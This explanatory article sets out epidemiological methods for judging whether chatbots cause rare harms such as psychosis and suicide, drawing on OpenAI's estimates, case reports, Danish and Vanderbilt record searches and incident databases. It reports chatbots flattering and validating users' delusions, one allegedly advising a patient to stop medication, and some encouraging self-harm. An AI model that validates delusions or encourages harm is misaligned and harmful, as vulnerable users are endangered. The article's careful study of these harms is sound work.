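# Detecting Rare Harms from AI Chatbots with Case-Control and Other Observational Studies

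## Why counting cases cannot show whether chatbots cause rare harms

Chatbots are conversational AI systems that the public uses directly. Some are for general purposes, the best known being OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others are for companionship. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. A small number of them have developed psychosis, harmed themselves or died by suicide after intensive use. The press often calls the psychotic cases "AI psychosis", an informal term for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), a California court has combined a number of mental-health lawsuits over ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

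Whether chatbots caused any of these harms is a question for epidemiology, the study of how often illnesses occur in populations and why. Epidemiologists have faced the same problem with medicines and vaccines. Very many people use a product, very few develop a serious illness, and some of those few became ill shortly after using it. Such cases are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot establish whether the product caused the illness, because some users would have fallen ill anyway and a count of cases does not show how many.

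### Basic terms

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. They may hold delusions (false beliefs that evidence does not shift) or hear or see things that are not there. Psychosis occurs in schizophrenia, after taking some drugs, and in severe bipolar disorder, where it can accompany mania (a spell of abnormally high mood and energy). Researchers often date a person's first episode from their first contact with a mental health service, which can come months after the first symptoms.

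The exposure is the factor whose effect a study examines, here a specified kind, amount and period of chatbot use. The outcome is the health event, such as a first episode of psychosis or a suicide. Incidence is the number of new cases divided by the total time people were observed, measured here in person-years. A person-year is one person observed for one year, so an incidence of 25 per 100,000 person-years could mean 25 new cases among 100,000 people observed for one year, or among 50,000 people observed for two.

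The risk ratio is the risk in exposed people divided by the risk in unexposed people. If 50 of every 100,000 intensive users had a first episode in a year, compared with 25 of every 100,000 other people (both figures are illustrative), the risk ratio would be 2. Even then, 99,950 of every 100,000 intensive users would not have a first episode that year.

A risk ratio can be above 1 even when the exposure has no effect. Confounding can produce this result. It occurs when a common cause of the exposure and the outcome creates or hides an association between them. For example, isolation might lead a person to talk to a chatbot for hours each night and separately raise the risk of psychosis. Bias, a systematic error in how researchers select people or record facts about them, can also produce it. If psychiatrists ask psychotic patients about chatbots and nobody asks healthy people, chatbot use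 will look more common among the ill than it is. Chance can produce a difference too, but a larger study reduces the effect of chance without reducing confounding or bias.

### What OpenAI's estimates measure

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). It estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users write messages with possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency, and that these make up about 0.01% of all messages. Around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Some users fall into both groups. OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially as its methods matured. Its February 2026 update reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new percentages.

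Chatbots have so many users that even a small percentage of them is a large number of people. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of possible mechanisms behind chatbot-related delusions, estimates from a base of over 800 million weekly users that half a million people show signs of psychosis or mania. The figure before rounding is 560,000, and the same base gives 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning.

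These are counts of conversations that match a description. A psychiatrist diagnoses psychosis by interviewing the patient, asking how long the symptoms have lasted, and checking for drugs or physical illness that could explain them, but a detection system has only the text. A novelist drafting a paranoid character, or a worried sister quoting her brother, may write nearly the same sentences as a patient. Other people become severely ill and never write about it.

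Rarity makes the problem worse, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A hypothetical detector might catch 99% of affected users and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the others. Among a million users, 100 would have the condition, and the detector would flag 99 of them along with about 1,000 people who do not have it. It would flag about 0.11% of users, eleven times the true share, and about ten of every eleven flags would be wrong. OpenAI's own error rates may be better or worse than this, but no one can convert 0.07% into a number of ill people without knowing those rates.

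Even if every flag were correct, the 0.07% figure would still mix people who became ill last week with people who have had schizophrenia for twenty years. If 0.3% of 800 million users had a long-standing psychotic illness (an illustrative share), that would be 2.4 million people, over four times the 560,000 with signs in a given week, so all 560,000 could come from that group. The weekly counts also can't be added up to give a yearly total, because the same 560,000 people might be flagged every week, or as many as 29 million different people might be flagged over the year.

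To tell whether a chatbot had an effect, one would need to know what share of the same users would have shown signs of psychosis if chatbots did not exist. A company's conversation data cannot show this because they contain no comparison group of people without chatbots.

### How many cases would occur by coincidence

Although nobody can observe that world, simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many users would fall ill in it:

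expected cases = users × incidence × time

Among 900 million chatbot users, an illustrative incidence of 25 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 person-years would give an expected 225,000 new cases a year (900,000,000 × 25 ÷ 100,000), or about 4,300 a week, even if the chatbot caused none of them. This estimate is proportional to both the number of users and the incidence.

| Weekly users | Illustrative first episodes per 100,000 person-years | Expected per year | Expected per week |
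|---|---|---|---|
| 900 million | 15 | 135,000 | 2,600 |
| 900 million | 25 | 225,000 | 4,300 |
| 900 million | 50 | 450,000 | 8,700 |
| 1.2 billion | 25 | 300,000 | 5,800 |

OpenAI gave the weekly figure of 1.2 billion users in the autumn of 2026. As Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains, this may exceed the number of distinct people. A 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities counted signed-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so someone who had two accounts or cleared their cookies could be counted twice. If a sixth of the 1.2 billion were duplicates (again, an illustrative figure), the expected number of cases would fall from 300,000 to 250,000.

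The incidence is the weaker input, because chatbot users are not a random sample of humanity. Age matters most. Gavin's *AI and psychosis*, an article from the University of Michigan's medical school, cites data from the research institute RAND showing that 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, as do 22% of those aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis. A disproportionately young user base would have a higher rate of first episodes than the general population even if chatbots were harmless. For illustration, if half of 900 million users had an annual incidence of 50 per 100,000 and the other half an incidence of 15, the expected number would be 292,500 a year instead of 225,000. The user base also changes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes it as becoming more global and more diverse, and a rate from one country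 may not hold in another. A serious calculation would apply measured rates separately by age, sex and country.

Counting only people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, as in the alarming cases, reduces the number of coincidental cases but does not remove the problem. Suppose 1% of the 900 million users, or nine million people, use chatbots that intensively. At the same illustrative incidence, 2,250 of them would have a first episode in a year by coincidence. That is about 43 a week, enough for a newspaper to report a new and genuine case every day.

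Case counts cannot rule out harm either. If intensive use doubled the risk of psychosis, the nine million intensive users would have 4,500 first episodes a year, half of them due to the chatbot, and the total among all users would rise from 225,000 to 227,250. That 1% increase would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in health statistics, so the overall rate of psychosis could look flat while more than two thousand people a year fell ill because of a chatbot.

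The same reasoning applies to suicide. If chatbots had no influence on suicide and the rate among users were an illustrative 10 deaths per 100,000 person-years, 90,000 of 900 million users would still die by suicide in a year, and some of them would have talked to a chatbot in their last days. A disturbing conversation may well show that a chatbot responded badly to a person in danger, but the conversation alone rarely shows whether that person would have lived without the chatbot.

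Augustin and colleagues point out that published cases are those severe enough to reach a clinic or the press, and that nobody knows how many intensive users remained well, so the cases cannot be used to estimate incidence. They conclude that no reported case has established a causal relationship.

### Starting an illness, worsening it or supplying its content

"Do chatbots cause psychosis?" is several questions. A chatbot might start an illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen an existing illness, or only supply the subject of delusions that would have formed anyway. Augustin and colleagues adopt a similar typology from Flathers and colleagues, in which the chatbot can be a catalyst of new symptoms, an amplifier of existing ones, a co-author of harmful narratives or the object of the delusion.

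Case counts mislead most easily when they are based on what a delusion is about. Delusions have long featured the technology of their day, and psychiatrists have recorded patients who believed that radio, television, satellites or computer chips controlled them. Someone who would once have believed that the television was sending them secret messages may now believe that a chatbot is. Reports of chatbot-themed psychosis would then rise from zero as chatbots spread, even if no additional people fell ill. A hypothetical region might have had 1,000 first episodes of psychosis a year before chatbots existed, and now have 50 a year that feature a chatbot. The yearly total would stay at 1,000 if the chatbot only supplied the theme, and rise to 1,050 if it caused all 50 illnesses. Random variation alone would move such a total between roughly 940 and 1,060 from year to year, so researchers could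 not tell from the regional statistics which had happened.

To find out whether chatbots worsen an existing illness, researchers need to study people who already have a diagnosis and measure outcomes such as relapse or days in hospital. In some of the cases that Augustin and colleagues review, a chatbot allegedly advised the user to stop taking medication. That advice could cause a relapse in someone whose illness began years before chatbots existed, and a study limited to first episodes would miss it. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, raises the possibility that some people who would have had an episode anyway had it earlier because of a chatbot. A one-year study would count those people as extra cases. A twenty-year study might find no difference in how many people ever fell ill, even though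 having an episode at 19 instead of 24 is a real harm.

Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in a person with no underlying vulnerability, but adds that nobody knows for sure. Gavin reports the views of Stephan Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department at the University of Michigan. Taylor says psychosis often follows a triggering event in a vulnerable person, such as taking a strong drug for the first time or the end of a relationship. He thinks talking to a chatbot that reinforces negative thoughts could be a new kind of trigger. In epidemiology, if a vulnerable person would have stayed well without the trigger, both the trigger and the vulnerability are causes of the illness. The person's vulnerability is therefore not a defence of the product, though people sometimes treat it as one.

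The illness may also drive the chatbot use. Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not a cause of it, and long nights with a chatbot may be too. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved first-episode patients. A figure like this cannot by itself show that chatbots started those illnesses, because the first episode may have been under way before the conversations became intense.

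### Trials, cohorts and case-control studies

Answering all these questions requires comparing people who used a chatbot in a certain way with similar people who did not. In a randomised trial, researchers create these groups by assigning volunteers at random to use a chatbot or go without, then count the outcomes in each group over a fixed time. Because the assignment does not depend on loneliness, family history or anything else about a person, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and in a large trial they hardly differ at all. If illness later differs between the groups by more than chance can explain, that is evidence that the chatbot caused the difference.

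For a rare illness the trial has to be enormous. Suppose chatbot use doubled the yearly risk of a first episode from 25 to 50 per 100,000, both illustrative. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

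where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.00025 and p₂ = 0.0005, n is about 94,000. The trial would enrol some 188,000 people and keep track of them for a year in order to compare about 24 first episodes in one group with 47 in the other. A smaller effect needs far more people, because the difference between the risks enters the formula squared: for an increase of half, from 25 to 37.5 per 100,000, each group would need about 314,000.

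Even this assumes that everyone sticks to their assigned group. Many would not, because chatbots are so easy to reach on a phone. If a fifth of the people assigned to abstain used a chatbot anyway, and a fifth of those assigned to use one did not, the risks in the two groups would move to 30 and 45 per 100,000 and the trial would need roughly 260,000 people per group. Chatbots also change faster than a trial can run. Transluce, an AI research organisation, tested 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 on simulated users in mental health crises and found that newer models respond much better when the crisis is obvious. The tests measured replies, not effects on anyone's health. Still, by the time a long trial produced an accurate estimate of a chatbot's risk, the version it tested might no longer exist.

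Ethical objections would probably rule out the trial before its size became a problem. Researchers are not allowed to assign people to hours of daily chatbot use to see whether some become psychotic or suicidal. Recruiting only people at high risk would produce more cases, so the trial would need fewer participants, but an ethics committee would want to exclude those people. Excluding them makes the trial safer but much less useful, since any effect may be concentrated among them. Short experiments with milder outcomes are easier to defend. Augustin and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, makes people more certain of their beliefs. Greater certainty is a plausible step towards a delusion, but most people who become more certain will never have one.

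In a cohort study, people choose for themselves whether and how to use chatbots. Researchers record that use, follow everyone forward in time and divide the incidence among exposed people by the incidence among unexposed people. Recording exposure before the outcome helps establish which came first, but users and non-users differ in many other ways, so confounding is again a problem. The study must also still be large. Among 10,000 intensive users, researchers would expect two or three first episodes in a year at the illustrative incidence, and five if the risk doubled. Cohorts become practical for outcomes this rare when researchers can link existing records on millions of people.

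A case-control study starts with people who have had the outcome, the cases. Researchers then sample controls from the source population, meaning the people who would have been counted as cases had they developed the outcome. They compare past chatbot use in the two groups, usually with an odds ratio, which approximates the risk ratio when the outcome is rare. A health service that covers four million people would see about 1,000 first episodes a year at the illustrative incidence. With two controls for each case, researchers would need to establish the chatbot use of 3,000 people instead of four million. But they would have to reconstruct that use after the event, from memory or stored conversations, and choose controls whose use is representative of the source population.

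## What case reports and health records have found

The evidence that chatbots might harm people begins with reports of individual patients. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman, "Ms. A", who had never had psychosis or mania. She worked in medicine and understood how language models work. She had a history of depression and anxiety and took an antidepressant and methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After a spell on call that left her 36 hours short of sleep, she began using OpenAI's GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

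She stayed up another night pressing ChatGPT for an answer. It warned her that it could not replace her brother, but it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were becoming real. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant and gave her antipsychotic medication. The delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

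Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, a model she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after her first stay, after sleeping little while travelling by air, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and returned to hospital for three days.

This report is unusually informative because the psychiatrists read the conversation logs and could see what the chatbot wrote as the delusion formed. Most accounts of chatbot-related psychosis depend on what someone remembers. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped the delusion form and was not merely its subject. They cannot say whether the patient would have become psychotic that week without the chatbot, since sleep loss and stimulants can each contribute to psychosis.

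The recurrence does not establish that the chatbot caused Ms. A's psychosis. When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a reaction, they check whether the reaction stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient takes it again. But before Ms. A relapsed, she had resumed the stimulant, lost sleep, stopped the antipsychotic and gone back to intensive chatbot use, and any of these could have brought the psychosis back. Pierre and colleagues count the relapse as evidence that the chatbot's role was partly coincidental, because the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

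Other published cases have similar complications. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a patient at a New Hampshire hospital who had both "AI psychosis" and substance-induced psychosis. In another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. Three cases are too few to show that drugs are usually involved, but they indicate that a larger study would have to record sleep, use of stimulants and other drugs, and when the first symptoms appeared.

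### The Danish record search

A health record search covers every patient in a service, so it does not depend on a clinician deciding that a case is worth publishing. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University who warned in 2023 that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, led one such search with two colleagues. They searched 10.7 million clinical notes from 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants or misspellings of each, generated by ChatGPT.

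The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read each note independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged the notes on 38 patients compatible with harm from chatbot use. The main problem was delusions in 11 of these patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. The others had problems such as mania, obsessions and anxiety, with fewer than five patients in each group. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or to ease loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

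The counts of 38 and 32 don't show that chatbots harm slightly more psychiatric patients than they help, because nobody asked these patients systematically about chatbots. A psychiatrist is likely to record that a chatbot agreed with a patient's paranoid belief, but unlikely to record that one suggested a recipe. Only 0.23% of the patients had any note that mentioned a chatbot. If, for illustration, 20% of them used one, there were about 10,800 users, and roughly one in 86 had such a note.

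*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that in some cases patients told clinicians they had used a chatbot but not what they had said to it. Østergaard believes that the 38 cases are "only the tip of the iceberg", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. He may be right that many more cases went unrecorded. But some of the 38 patients' illnesses might have taken the same course without a chatbot, and his team states that the study does not demonstrate causation.

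### The Vanderbilt record search

In October 2026, Zachary Bergson and colleagues published a similar search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The search covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there since December 2022, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). According to the abstract of the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and kept only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis, which left 73 people. Three raters read the notes and sorted them into 28 with "AI psychosis", 17 who used AI without apparent effect, and 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

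The 28 patients with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use are relevant to whether chatbots cause delusions or only supply their subject. If these patients really had not used a chatbot, AI entered their delusions through the wider culture. But the lack of a record is weak evidence that they had not used one, for the same reason that most chatbot users are missing from the Danish notes.

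Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 17 (61%) were in a first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without recorded use. The raters also classified the chatbot's role as catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object. *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the study, says they classified it as an amplifier for 64% of the patients (18 people), an object for 21% (six) and a catalyst for about 11% (three). They classified it as a co-author for none, and one patient fitted no category.

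The raters counted the chatbot as a catalyst in only three patients, so they did not think it had brought on new symptoms in at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are confused by what is happening to them and "hungry for answers". In this explanation, the illness begins first and leads the person to the chatbot, which may then make it worse.

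The high share of first episodes may also have a more mundane explanation. Clinicians usually take a long history from a new patient, including their activities in recent weeks, so they may be more likely to discover chatbot use than with someone they have treated for years. First-episode patients also tend to be younger, and younger people may use chatbots more. The raters' system for classifying cases has not been clinically validated, and all the patients came from one medical centre.

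### Why the two percentages are not risks

The Danish team found possible harm in 0.07% of patients and the Vanderbilt team found "AI psychosis" in 0.013%. It is tempting to conclude that Danish patients faced five times the risk. (The match with OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users is a coincidence.)

| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 53,974 in psychiatric services | 215,712 who received mental health care |
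| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Search words | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings | AI keywords, including "ChatGPT" and "AI" |
| What counted | Any possible psychiatric harm | Psychosis linked to chatbot use |
| Cases | 38 (0.070%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| Delusions or psychosis only | 11 (0.020%) | 28 (0.013%) |

Most of the gap comes from what each team counted. If the Danish figure includes only the 11 patients whose main problem was delusions, it falls to 0.020%, which is about one and a half times the Vanderbilt figure instead of more than five times. The remaining difference could easily come from differences in how ill the patients were, which words the teams searched for and how much clinicians wrote down, or from chance.

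Both percentages divide the recorded cases by all patients, including those who never used a chatbot, so they don't measure the risk of using one. Neither team knew how many patients used chatbots, so neither could calculate a risk ratio. The Vanderbilt researchers also discarded notes about AI when the patient did not have psychosis, which removed people who had used a chatbot without becoming psychotic. Their 28 documented cases are compatible with no association between chatbot use and psychosis, or with a strong one. As an illustration, there would be no association if 40% of Vanderbilt's patients used chatbots whether or not they had psychosis, and a strong one if 60% of those with psychosis did and 40% of those without.

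The counts help explain why psychiatrists' impressions differ so much. In Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, recalls that after reading the press reports he expected many patients, but they never came. Clinicians at Vanderbilt, by contrast, began their study because they had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Yet 28 cases in 40 months is less than one a month across an entire medical centre. At that rate, most psychiatrists could see none in a year, while a few who happened to see two might well think something new was happening.

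### Did cases increase because of GPT-4o?

The Vanderbilt researchers point out that 24 of their 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and they connect this with the model's sycophancy. The study covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it, so if cases had occurred at a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 would have come after the release. At that rate, the probability of 24 or more doing so by chance would be about 1 in 800.

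Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but a constant rate was unlikely anyway, because far more people were using chatbots by the end of the study. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. These figures allow an estimate of how many cases would follow the release if the risk per user never changed. The calculation below assumes that the number of users grew linearly between those dates and stayed at 850 million after December 2025. The figures do not go back to the start of the study, so the calculation tries two illustrative starting points.

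| Assumption | Share of cases after release | Number out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant number of cases per month | 57% | 16 |
| Constant risk per user, starting from no users in December 2022 | 88% | 25 |
| Constant risk per user, starting from 100 million users | 84% | 23 or 24 |
| Observed at Vanderbilt | 86% | 24 |

Growth in use is enough to account for the whole excess, even before allowing for clinicians having become more alert to chatbots. This calculation is rough because it uses the number of ChatGPT users worldwide, and psychiatric patients in Tennessee may have taken up chatbots sooner or later than everyone else. GPT-4o may still have raised the risk, because four cases before its release are too few to measure how the risk changed.

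The patients also may not have been using GPT-4o. "ChatGPT" was the matching search word for only 54% of the "AI psychosis" group, and a clinical note may not name the model. GPT-4o's release date is also a questionable marker of sycophancy, because OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025, eleven months after the release, that an update had made the model excessively sycophantic. A better test would compare the weeks just before and after such an update, when the number of users hardly changed.

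### Accounts from users and their families

Psychiatric records leave out people who never see a psychiatrist. Some of these people, or their relatives, have written to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses submitted through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

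Clinicians judged that 102 of the 185 accounts (55%) described delusions, most often grandiose ones. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Isolation, broken relationships, lost jobs and hospital admissions were common, and four accounts from people close to a user described a death by suicide. Everyone who filled in the form already suspected a chatbot of causing harm, so these figures cannot show how often users are harmed.

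Two clinicians rated each account separately, and a third resolved disagreements. Morrin and colleagues report how often the first two agreed and also Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The raters agreed 70.8% of the time on whether an account described delusions. Kappa was 0.52, which implies they would have agreed about 39% of the time by chance. Raw agreement can be misleading when something is rare. The raters agreed on harm to other people in 93.5% of accounts, but mostly because so few accounts mentioned it, and kappa was only 0.27.

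The raters agreed perfectly on deaths by suicide and almost perfectly on self-harm. They agreed much less, with a kappa of 0.35, on whether the account described the first appearance of a new mental illness. Experienced clinicians often could not tell this from a short account written months later. Whether the illness was new is among the most important facts for deciding whether chatbots start illnesses or worsen existing ones.

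Users and the people close to them also gave very different pictures:

| Feature | Users' own accounts | Accounts by others |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| First appearance of a mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Part of the difference is probably real. People who have lost insight do not recognise that their beliefs are delusional, so they are less likely to report them than a worried spouse is. Relatives may also write mainly about the most severe cases. They seldom see the conversations, which may be why so few of them said the chatbot encouraged harm.

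Some of the difference also came from the forms. The form for relatives and friends had a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, but none about earlier diagnoses. The combined finding that 32% of people had a previous mental illness is therefore almost certainly too low, and the 55% among users who wrote for themselves is a better guide. For the same reason, a relative's description of a new illness does not show that the person was well before.

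In most accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. This period overlaps with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, although Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that the timing may only reflect growing use. The website form may also have contributed, since the group's data begin in August 2025 and people who find a form are more likely to report a recent harm than one from two years earlier.

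### News reports and incident databases

News reports have reached far more people than any of these studies, and they emphasise the worst outcomes. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) covers 71 articles from Google News about 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 (57%) reported a suicide. The abstract describes the 57% as a percentage of cases, but it must be a percentage of articles, because there were only 36 cases. The 35 articles could describe 35 different deaths or far fewer, since several outlets may have covered the same death.

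The same problem affects the comparison by age. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. This does not show that chatbots are more dangerous to teenagers, because newspapers may be more likely to cover a teenager's death than a teenager's stay in hospital, and to return to it when the family sues. Lawsuits appeared in 42 of the 45 articles for which Hudon could code legal action.

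Few of the articles contain the evidence an epidemiologist would need. Of the 71, only one relied mainly on police or medical documents, while 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots. Only four explicitly mentioned another possible explanation for what had happened. The sample is also narrower than the search dates suggest. Hudon looked for articles from November 2022 onwards but read only the first 100 results of each search, and every article that qualified appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. The sample therefore does not include six press reports from May to August 2025 that Pierre and colleagues cite.

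Incident databases try to collect such reports systematically. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors and human editors. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses language models to find and classify news stories. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The OECD monitor had eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

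Duplicates accumulate because the monitor groups articles over a rolling window of four days. A story about a death, another about the lawsuit a month later and a third about the trial can become separate incidents. In the AI Incident Database, a few entries can dominate the total. Its 12 matches for 2025 included six individual cases, but two entries accounted for nearly all of the estimated harms, which numbered between about 10,000 and 110,000. One of the two was based on OpenAI's own estimate, from conversation data, of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

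The Danish record search changed in a similar way when it became an entry in the OECD's monitor. The entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (OECD, 2026), includes an automated explanation that chatbot use "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides", although the Danish researchers say they have not shown causation. Anyone who counted this entry alongside news reports would be treating a study of cases as a new case.

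Mengesha and colleagues also tried to separate the amount of harm from the amount of use. They defined harm as an inadequate reply rather than injury to a user, and estimated that American conversations with such replies rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the proportion with an inadequate reply fell from 60% to about a third. These estimates are fragile because the researchers applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to every chatbot throughout both years and took the quality of replies from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations. Still, they show how total harm can increase while the average conversation becomes safer.

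### How publicity affects the number of cases

A count of recorded cases depends on three quantities:

recorded cases = users × cases per user × proportion of cases that someone records

Publicity can change the last of these within weeks. Nine million intensive users would have about 2,250 first episodes of psychosis a year by coincidence, as calculated in the previous section. If doctors, relatives or journalists connected 1% of these with a chatbot in one year and 5% in the next (illustrative figures), the recorded cases would rise from about 23 to 113, even though nobody's risk had changed. If the number of users also doubled, there would be about 225 recorded cases in the second year.

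Publicity can increase the number of recorded cases in several ways. A psychiatrist who has read about "AI psychosis" may ask about chatbots and record the answer. A mother who had blamed her son's illness on cannabis may look through his phone for chatbot conversations. Someone who is already becoming psychotic may read the news coverage and start to believe that a chatbot is sending messages. Østergaard attributes part of the increase in the Danish notes to greater staff awareness, which he welcomes because it uncovers cases they would have missed.

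Publicity also influences which hospitals carry out a study. Vanderbilt's clinicians searched their records because they had already noticed an increase. A hospital that had noticed nothing would have less reason to search, and might never publish a low count. To reduce these problems, a health service could ask every patient the same questions about chatbot use, whatever their diagnosis, so that what clinicians had read would no longer affect whom they asked.

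### How drug safety researchers use reports

Drug regulators have long had to work with reports of this kind. They collect them in spontaneous reporting systems, databases of suspected side effects sent in by companies, health professionals and patients. The best known are FAERS in the United States, EudraVigilance in Europe and the World Health Organization's VigiBase. Because these databases do not show how many people took a drug without side effects, researchers cannot use them to calculate the risk of a side effect. Instead they use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

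A hypothetical system for AI products might have received 10,000 reports (all the figures are illustrative):

| | Chatbot X | All other products |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | a = 30 | b = 70 |
| Every other problem | c = 970 | d = 8,930 |

Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, describe two common measures. The proportional reporting ratio, in their version, divides the chatbot's share of psychosis reports by its share of all other reports:

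PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 0.30 ÷ 0.098 = 3.1

The reporting odds ratio uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (30 × 8,930) ÷ (70 × 970) = 3.9

The usual 95% confidence interval, exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)], runs from 2.6 to 6.1. An investigator would regard this as a signal, meaning a reason to look further. It would not mean that users of chatbot X had 3.9 times the risk of psychosis, because the table counts only reports and leaves out people who had nothing to report.

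Changes in reporting can easily distort the ratio. If news coverage doubled the psychosis reports about chatbot X to 60 and changed nothing else, the reporting odds ratio would double to 7.9. If instead 5,000 more customers complained that chatbot X gave wrong answers, c would rise to 5,970 and the ratio would fall to 0.64. The signal would disappear even though the number of psychosis reports had not changed. Tan and colleagues list under-reporting, selection bias, confounding and poor information about exposure among the reasons researchers cannot infer causation from such data.

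Chatbots lack even this imperfect system. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw mainly on news stories, which editors choose for their interest. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. The law does not require authorities to combine or publish those reports, and its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. Laws in California and New York apply to a few leading developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over AI. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specific to AI.

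A useful database would also have to identify the product more precisely than most reports do. A packet of tablets has a name, a dose and a batch number, but a company can change a chatbot overnight without renaming it, and a relative may know only that the person "used ChatGPT". Choosing a comparison would also be difficult. If every report concerned a chatbot, researchers could find out whether psychosis featured more often in reports about one than another. But if all chatbots raised the risk equally, none would stand out, and researchers could detect the harm only by comparing users with people who did not use chatbots.

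## Choosing cases and controls and calculating the odds ratio

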